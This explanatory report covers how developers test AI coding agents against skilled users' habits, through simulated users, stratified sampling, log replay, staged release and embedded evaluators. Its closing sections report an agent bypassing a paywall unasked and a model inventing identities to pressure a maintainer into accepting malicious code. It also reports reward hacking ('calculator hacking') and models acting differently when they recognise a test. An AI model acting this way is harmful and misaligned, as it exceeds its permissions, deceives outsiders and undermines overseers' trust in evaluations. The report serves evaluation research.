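The simulated user in SWE-Together can't interrupt the agent mid-turn, edit files or see the screen. The simulation therefore leaves out interruptions, one of the few habits known to differ between new and experienced users.

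In *UserSWE*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) let the simulated user's style change from one message to the next. They define eight styles by combining a clear or vague description of the problem with one of four views of its cause: none, correct, slightly off or wrong. For example, if a program exports dates a day early, a clear user with the correct idea might say that the dates are early and ask whether the time zone conversion runs twice. A vague user with the wrong idea might say that the export looks off and blame the template.

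The researchers measured how often developers used each style, and how they moved between styles, in 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant. They then sampled a sequence of styles for each of 72 tasks, so every agent faced the same changes in the user. A separate store of facts limits what the simulated user can reveal, and a check blocks names that appear only in the correct solution.

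They also tested four agents on 50 of the tasks with a user who was always clear and correct. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when an agent solves a task in fewer turns.

| Agent | Always clear and correct | Changing style |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.688 | 0.668 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.656 | 0.580 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.628 | 0.562 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.428 | 0.470 |

Three of the four agents did worse with the more realistic user than with the ideal one, and Astra's score fell the most. Kimi K3 did better with the more realistic user, so an ideal user isn't always easier for an agent. The ranking also changed with the length of the conversation. On all 72 tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 solved the most in a single turn (31.9%, against 12.5% for Astra), but by the eighth turn Astra had solved the most (81.9%, against 76.4% for Claude Fable 5.1).

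### One bug with an exacting user and a vague one

*SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) gives its simulated user one of three roles based on patterns in SWE-chat. The Expert Nitpicker makes precise corrections, the Vague Requester gives broad instructions and leaves the details to the agent, and the Mind Changer changes direction partway through. A second model checks that every message fits the role and moves the task forward.

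The researchers ran the same agent with each role on a bug in Astropy, a software library for astronomy. With the Expert Nitpicker, the agent first put code in the wrong file and changed an unrelated one. The simulated user told it to undo both changes and later specified the exact code for one line. The agent fixed the bug in four turns without breaking anything.

When the simulated user was the Vague Requester, the agent first proposed a one-line change that appears to have been the right fix. The simulated user then asked whether it would work for every combination of models, and the agent rewrote much of the file. The rewrite fixed the original bug but broke 10 of the 13 tests that had passed before, and the simulated user replied that it looked fine.

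This is a believable way for a vague request to cause damage, but the evidence is one run with each role. Across 11 tasks, the agent succeeded in four with the Expert Nitpicker, four with the Mind Changer, three with the Vague Requester, and three when it received the whole task at once with no simulated user. Differences of one task in 11 could easily be due to chance.

Both simulated users also had the correct solution in their instructions. The Vague Requester was vague despite knowing the fix, while a real person may be vague because they don't know what the fix should look like. The Expert Nitpicker could spot the misplaced code without the experience a real developer would need. The comparison therefore shows the effect that a change in communication can have, but little about how skilled and unskilled people differ. Brehme and colleagues don't intend the roles to represent groups of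 users, and they have not yet compared their simulated sessions with human ones.

### An expert's tone without an expert's habits

A simulator that reproduces its logs accurately will produce skilled behaviour about as rarely as it appears in the logs. In the sessions that Wu, Luo and colleagues studied, 19% of users began with a clear description and a correct idea of the cause. Among sessions with at least five turns on the same problem, only 2.81% of users stayed clear and correct for five turns in a row. If the simulated users match that rate, 50 five-turn tasks would include one or two such users on average, with about a one in four chance of including none. Being clear and correct is not an especially unusual form of skill, and rarer forms would appear less often.

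Developers can tell a model to play an expert user, but the label may change little beyond the tone. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) simulates a senior developer who writes short, exacting messages, modelled on SWE-chat's Expert Nitpicker. That was the most common type of user in SWE-chat, so the persona represents typical behaviour among early adopters, but it is not a good guide to the few people who run five agents with their own plug-ins and leave them working for an hour.

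Message logs also omit much of what makes someone skilled. They may show that a developer accepted a change, but not whether they read the code first or were watching another agent at the time. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) proposes simulated users with adjustable clarity, consistency and expertise, and calls measuring their realism an open challenge. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) offers a more demanding test, which simulates individual developers and checks whether each simulated person responds to a different agent only in ways the real developer would. Running that test separately on novices and experts would show whether simulators preserve the difference between them.

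Some expert-only failures don't require a realistic simulated expert, because the conditions alone cause them. A script can create those conditions by starting five agents, turning on automatic approval or continuing a session until the product compacts its history. The compaction experiments described earlier found lost instructions this way. Realism matters much more when the failure depends on what the user asks for, notices or decides to leave alone.

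None of the comparisons with people appears to cover the following behaviour by skilled users:

- interrupting an agent during a turn, or deciding not to
- dividing work among several agents and switching attention between them
- choosing which actions to approve automatically and which results to check afterwards
- editing files while the agent works on the same project
- restarting a session or repeating a rule because compaction is near
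- building up a personal setup over weeks and knowing its quirks
- working quickly enough for the timing of messages to matter.

The study of personalised skills comes closest to testing personal setups. Its simulated follow-up requests at least partly matched the real ones in 87–93% of cases across all four skill conditions. But the study measured what developers asked for next, not how they chose or maintained their skills.

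### Screening with simulators and checking with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues argue that simulators are still useful if people check some of the results. Developers can use simulated users to compare many agents, then have people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers each subject and includes easy and hard ones. If the agents' ranking stays the same, developers have good reason to trust the wider comparison.

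A small number of sessions with real people works well for confirming a problem that a simulator has found. Suppose simulated users find a failure that seems to occur in one of every five sessions with a certain plug-in. If that rate is right for real people too, the failure has about a 96% chance of occurring at least once in 14 of their sessions with the plug-in.

A small human check is much less useful for finding failures the simulators missed. If a failure occurs in 1 of 200 skilled sessions and begins with an interruption, a simulator that can't interrupt will never find it, and 100 sessions with skilled people have only about a 39% chance of finding it. If people repeat only the tasks that gave simulated users trouble, the chance may be even lower, because the simulated results wouldn't show where the failure occurs. Some human sessions therefore have to be chosen without regard to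 what the simulators found, and the people in them need to be free to work as they usually do.

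## Choosing testers and sessions to match real use

A developer can look for failures that only skilled users reach by testing far more skilled sessions than a random sample would contain. The surplus distorts the overall failure rate, but simple arithmetic corrects it. The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Measure the usage distribution, from logs where possible.
2. Divide sessions into strata by the user's tenure, the user's domain expertise, the length of the session and the setup.
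3. Decide what a failure in each stratum would cost.
4. Sample each stratum separately, with enough sessions in each to find the failures that matter there.
5. Reweight the results, so that each stratum counts towards the overall rate in proportion to real use.

According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. By the same reasoning, tests can support a claim that a product works for its heaviest users only to the extent that they reproduce heavy use.

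### Operational profiles and strata

Software engineers have measured and divided up use in this way for decades. John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, described a method in *Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering* (1993). A developer lists, in order, the customers, kinds of user, system modes, functions and individual operations, and estimates each one's share of total use. For an AI agent, the customers might be hospitals and software companies, the users might be pharmacists and programmers, and the modes might include automatic approval and running several agents at once. Musa later advised developers to give rare but critical operations extra test cases, because tests chosen strictly in proportion to use would rarely cover them.

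Three levels each of tenure, expertise, session length and setup make 81 combinations, and testing 300 sessions in each would take 24,300 sessions. A plan that only sets a minimum for each level needs fewer. For example, it could require 300 sessions from long-standing users, 300 that continue after the product compacts the history, and 300 with parallel agents. A session that meets all three conditions counts towards all three minimums. Some combinations may still have no sessions, so any combination that engineers suspect of causing failures, or that is common among heavy users in the logs, should have its own stratum.

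Expertise varies by task, so the developer has to sort sessions rather than people, and one person's sessions can fall in different strata. The developer also shouldn't sort sessions by anything that results from a failure, such as a complaint. Skilled users complain more readily, so a stratum of "demanding users" would include failures that other people also encountered but didn't complain about.

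When a failure can happen at any step, the developer should weight each stratum by its share of all the agents' steps, not its share of sessions.

### 300 skilled sessions and 700 others

Suppose, as before, that skilled users account for 2% of sessions, that a failure occurs in 1 of 200 of their sessions, and that no other users encounter it. A developer runs 1,000 test sessions, 300 with skilled users and 700 with everyone else. By the detection formula, there is about a 78% chance that the failure occurs at least once in the 300 skilled sessions, compared with 9.5% for 1,000 sessions that mirror real use.

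To estimate how often any failure occurs overall, the developer multiplies the rate in each stratum by that stratum's share of real use:

overall rate = 0.02 × (rate in skilled sessions) + 0.98 × (rate in other sessions)

Of a million real sessions, 20,000 are skilled, so each of the 300 skilled test sessions represents about 67 real ones. Each of the other 700 represents 1,400. If the failure turns up in two of the skilled test sessions, the developer estimates 133 cases per million sessions, compared with a true number of 100 in this example.

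Reweighting matters most for failures that any user can encounter. Suppose a different failure occurs in 15 of the 300 skilled sessions (5%) and 7 of the 700 others (1%). The raw rate is 2.2% (22 of 1,000 sessions), but the weighted rate is only 1.08%. Reporting the raw rate would make the failure look about twice as common as it is.

The extra sessions with skilled users make the overall estimate a little less precise, but the estimate for skilled users much more precise. For this common failure, the overall standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is 0.37 percentage points, compared with 0.33 in a sample that mirrored real use. For skilled users alone, the standard error falls from 4.9 points to 1.3.

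If none of the 300 skilled sessions fails, the true failure rate may still be well above zero. When the rate is p, all 300 sessions succeed with probability (1 − p)^300, which drops to 5% when p is about 1%. The rule of three approximates the upper 95% bound on the failure rate as 3/n after n sessions without a failure, which gives 1% for 300 sessions. A 1% failure rate among the 20,000 skilled sessions in every million would mean 200 failures, twice as many as occur in the example. The developer would need about 600 skilled sessions without a failure to bring the bound down to the example's true rate of 1 in 200.

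If none of the testers are skilled, reweighting can't help, because a weight multiplies a measured rate and the developer hasn't measured the rate for skilled users. The results would be compatible with a failure in every skilled session, or 20,000 in a million. Nor can the developer assume that skilled users encounter the failure as often as everyone else, since by definition only skilled users reach it.

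The weights may be wrong. If skilled users account for 4% of sessions, the failure is twice as common overall as the developer thinks. But the chance of finding it in 300 skilled sessions is 78% whatever the weights are, so a developer with poor logs can still search for failures.

### Neyman's rule and the cost of a failure

In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman showed how to divide a sample among strata to make the overall estimate as precise as possible. Each stratum's part of the sample should be proportional to its share of the population times the standard deviation within it. A session either fails or doesn't, so the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the stratum's failure rate.

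The allocation depends heavily on how often the failure occurs in each group. If it occurs in 5% of skilled sessions and 1% of others, the rule assigns only 43 of 1,000 sessions to skilled users. If it occurs in 1 of 200 skilled sessions and 1 of a million others, the rule assigns them about 590 of the 1,000. The developer also needs to know these rates in advance, but the tests are meant to measure them. A small pilot can supply rough rates for common failures, but it will usually miss rare ones, and a group with an estimated rate of zero would get no sessions.

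Neyman's rule also treats every failure as equally harmful. Suppose that each failure in a skilled user's session wastes an eight-hour working day, while 1% of other users' sessions hit a fault that wastes three minutes. In a million sessions, the skilled users' 100 failures would waste 800 hours in total, and the other users' 9,800 failures would waste 490.

A developer can account for this by multiplying each stratum's standard deviation by the harm a failure does there. If failures do ten times as much harm in skilled sessions, the allocation for those sessions rises from 43 to 309. But if a stratum's sessions cost four times as much to run, its allocation relative to the other strata is halved.

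These estimates of harm are partly guesses, and a few severe cases can dominate them. Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes that Tang and colleagues collected did damage that was hard to reverse. If each of those did 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary episode, they would account for about 40% of the total harm. So it is safer to first give every important stratum enough sessions to find a serious failure, and then apply Neyman's rule only to the remaining sessions.

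### Three people or three hundred

Three hundred sessions from three people provide less information than 300 sessions from 300 people, because one person's sessions resemble each other. Suppose one in ten skilled users has the setup that triggers the failure, and the failure occurs in 1 of 20 of those users' sessions. The average failure rate across all skilled users' sessions is then 1 in 200.

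| Who supplies the 300 skilled sessions | Chance of finding the failure |
|---|---|
| 3 people, 100 sessions each | 27% |
| 30 people, 10 sessions each | 71% |
| 100 people, 3 sessions each | 76% |
| 300 people, 1 session each | 78% |

With three people, there is a 73% chance that none of them has the setup, in which case they could test for years without finding the failure. Survey statisticians measure the precision lost by repeating sessions with the same person using the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sessions per person and ρ is the correlation between sessions by the same person. In this example ρ is about 0.045, so the design effect for three people is about 5.5. Their 300 sessions therefore give about as precise an estimate of the failure rate as one session each from 55 people.

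The rule of three gives too low an upper bound here if the developer sets n to 300, because the sample has only three people. If none of the three has the faulty setup, up to 63% of skilled users could still have it, at 95% confidence.

Testing with thirty people recovers most of the loss, and ten sessions each may be better than one. A tester who returns several times can build up a history and change settings, which someone who stays for an hour has no reason to do.

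### Recruiting skilled users or training new ones

The most direct way to get sessions from skilled users is to pay them. METR had trouble doing this for its productivity trial, mainly because participants had to do half of their work without AI. One developer avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. A search for failures doesn't need a comparison without AI, so participants can work as they normally do, which largely removes METR's main difficulty. People may still hesitate to show their real projects to a tester's employer.

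The cost is modest for short sessions. At the $150 an hour that METR first paid, testers' pay for 300 one-hour sessions would come to $45,000, plus the cost of running the model. Five-hour sessions would raise the pay to $225,000, and specialists such as surgeons would presumably want more.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of subject experts who tested ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 on complete biology scenarios of their own, then rated the models' help in surveys. The same format would suit a search for failures that only skilled users reach, because the experts choose the workflow. But OpenAI used the panel to judge how much the models could help a novice, and it selected people for their knowledge of biology, which doesn't guarantee that they are skilled at using AI agents.

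Another option is to give such experts several weeks with the tool before the test. That may not be enough, since the users in Anthropic's data who relied most on automatic approval had completed about 750 sessions. At five sessions each working day, a new tester would need about seven months to reach that number.

Testers can copy some habits of skilled users on the first day, such as turning on automatic approval or starting five agents. Learning when to leave an agent alone and which of its reports to doubt takes longer, and a personal setup takes months to build. The developer could shorten the wait by asking long-time users to share copies of their instructions, skills and plug-ins for testing, with private details removed.

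### Replaying real conversations

Logs of real conversations contain skilled users' habits without anyone having to recruit them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, explain how OpenAI replays such logs to test a new model:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an older model.
2. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
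3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and another model checks the replies for known kinds.
5. After the release, they compare the forecasts with what happened in real use.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They compared replay with OpenAI's collection of difficult prompts, which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, replay had predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts in 7 of 13. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change, partly because many rates hardly moved.

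A replay includes the whole earlier conversation, so it can test the 200th turn without anyone repeating the first 199. Williams and colleagues also sampled individual turns rather than whole conversations, so a 100-turn conversation supplied 100 times as many candidates as a single-turn one. This gives long sessions much more weight than a random sample of sessions would. Models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, but they showed signs of this about as often in replayed conversations as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests.

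Replay is least accurate where skilled users rely on the product most. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned a form of reward hacking called calculator hacking. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the replay environment and the real product. With a perfect copy of the environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Agents use far more tools than a chat does, so an imperfect copy probably distorts forecasts about agents more. The researchers report that simulating the tools is promising, even for the agents OpenAI uses internally.

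Apart from those tool experiments, the data excluded Codex, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, OpenAI's own staff and any conversation with an attached file. Much skilled use probably falls in these groups. Replaying a single reply also can't show whether the user would have interrupted, or what five agents would have done to the same files.

A random sample of turns has the same weakness as a random sample of sessions. Williams and colleagues aimed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in at least about 3 of 100,000 turns. The failure in the running example occurs in 10 of 100,000 sessions. If sessions average four turns and the failure affects one turn in each of those 10 sessions, it occurs in 2.5 of 100,000 turns, just below that threshold. A developer could solve this at almost no extra cost by taking a third of the replayed turns from skilled users' sessions and then reweighting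 the results.

### Privacy and habits that change

Privacy limits what a developer can replay. OpenAI analyses only conversations from users who allow it to use their data, and removes identifying details first. Professionals with confidential work may refuse more often than others. If 30% of skilled users and 60% of everyone else agree, skilled sessions make up 1% of the available logs even though they are 2% of real use. The developer can correct the share by reweighting, since it can count sessions without reading them. But the people who refused may also work differently, for instance with client files or private systems, and reweighting can't recover habits missing from the logs.

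OpenAI acknowledges that independent evaluators generally can't see real conversations at all. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chats, as a substitute, and it gave weaker but still informative forecasts. For business customers, it may be better to let each company run the replay on its own records and report only the number of failures in each stratum.

Logs also describe past use, and last quarter's weights may be wrong by the time a model reaches its users, because heavy use of agents can spread to a new department within months. If only the mix of users changes, the developer can apply the new shares to the old stratified results without running another test. For instance, if skilled users grow from 2% to 10% of sessions, the overall rate of the common failure in the earlier example rises from 1.08% to 1.4%.

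New habits are harder to match because no log contains them yet. The best available guide is probably the small group whose use already looks extreme, such as AI companies' own staff and customers who run agents around the clock. Their sessions may have almost no weight in today's estimate, but they are still worth testing if other people will soon work that way.

### Staged release and monitoring

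In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a small group first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. Companies often choose the group at random. If a product has a million sessions a day, a random 1% is 10,000 sessions, of which 200 are skilled, and the failure in the running example occurs about once a day. If the developer instead offers the version to 2,000 heavy users who each have five sessions a day, there are still 10,000 sessions, but the failure occurs about 50 times a day.

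Testing a new model in users' own work captures setups, deadlines and habits that a laboratory can't reproduce. But the users bear any damage, and heavy users are the most likely to have automatic approval turned on. A developer should therefore ask for volunteers, keep the old version available and make the agent's work easy to undo. The developer can also keep a random half of the volunteers on the old version for a week. Without that comparison, the developer can't tell whether a failure came from the new model or from the difficulty of the users' tasks.

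Monitoring after release covers everyone, including people with setups that nobody thought to test. OpenAI has models search past conversations for signs that the user's mood worsened, then consider whether something ChatGPT did was the cause. Like complaints, this method misses failures that users don't react to, so it should work better for skilled users than for beginners. It may therefore make a failure that affects both groups look like one that only experts encounter.

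Reviewing sessions chosen at random within each stratum avoids that bias. In the running example, a thousand sessions from skilled users would contain about five cases of the failure, while a thousand from all users would most likely contain none. The developer can turn those cases into new tests, though these would cover only failures that have already happened.

### Embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators who work within an AI company might be well placed to use its products as skilled users do. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like" access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto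 their findings, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with narrower arrangements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with its own task:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them under control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
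- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) makes the same criticism but welcomes the choice of assessors and their subjects.

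Even full employee-like access would give evaluators information and tools but not users' habits, which come from doing ordinary work with the product for a long time. METR's first study under its arrangement with Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), illustrates the difference. It examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the study. They interviewed about fifteen employees and used Anthropic's free tokens mostly for data analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

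If those evaluators had instead spent all their time on ordinary tasks, at five sessions a day, they would have produced about 690 sessions. That is enough in principle to find a failure that occurs in 1 of 200 sessions, but the design effect would have been large because the sessions would have come from a handful of people in one profession. If the evaluators stayed for years, they would probably start to work the way the AI company's staff do, and the company's own testing already covers those habits.

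The consulting firm Accenture, which also evaluates Anthropic's models, may know more about customers. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says it values Accenture's understanding of how businesses use AI in practice. Accenture helps companies in many industries adopt AI, so it could at least recruit skilled people from those companies. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years, so $45,000 for a few hundred skilled sessions looks affordable.

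Testers' access to the software around the model also matters, because skilled users change that software with plug-ins, saved skills and approval settings. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at the AI company Hugging Face, has warned that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the surrounding software's effects, EconoTimes reports.

Embedded evaluators could contribute more by checking how a company samples its tests, including what share of test sessions last as long as the longest 1% of real ones, how many different people supplied the skilled sessions, and whether the weights match current logs. METR has already reviewed some of Anthropic's internal data on AI usage, so a company can provide this kind of access. Publishing the answers may be harder. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and figures on customers' use are also commercially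 sensitive. A company could instead publish a simple ratio, such as the skilled share of test sessions divided by the skilled share of real ones, which would show how well the tests represent skilled use while revealing little about the business.

### Realistic tests that affect real people

Tests that match real use more closely can also do more damage. Skilled users let agents browse the web, log in to services and publish their work, so a faithful test does the same. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

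This can happen during ordinary work as well as in hacking tests. Bot Mutiny, citing Anthropic's account, reports that during an internal statistics project Claude got around a paywall to collect vote counts from the state of Georgia, although nobody had asked it to. Anthropic says Claude did not access individual voters' records. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code.

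Suspending internet access during tests protects outsiders, but customers use the product with the internet connected, and much of their work depends on it. Replay has shown that forecasts can become much less accurate when the test environment differs from the product. But many expert-only failures don't need the internet. Agents can lose instructions at compaction or overwrite each other's files on an isolated computer, so a developer can test for those failures offline with very little loss.

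For the remaining failures, the test system could hold back every action that affects the outside world. It would store the email or purchase without completing it, tell the agent that it went through, and let a person review it later. The agent could then carry on as it would for a customer. This is a better compromise than requiring a person to approve every action first. Prior approval would be safe, but it would remove automatic approval, which may be the condition that causes the failure. Holding actions back doesn't work when the next step depends on a reply from someone outside the test, and the model may behave differently if it detects that the action was not completed.

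Stratified sampling also reduces the danger because it needs fewer live sessions. Suppose each session has a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone outside the test. A developer who mirrors real use needs 29,956 sessions for a 95% chance of finding the failure in the running example, and those sessions also carry a 95% chance of harming at least one outsider. With 598 skilled sessions, the developer has the same chance of finding the failure but about a 6% chance of harming an outsider. Skilled sessions are probably riskier than average, since the agents in them do more and ask less. If they are ten times as risky, the chance of harm rises to about 45%, less than half that of the mirrored sample but still far too high to accept without safeguards.
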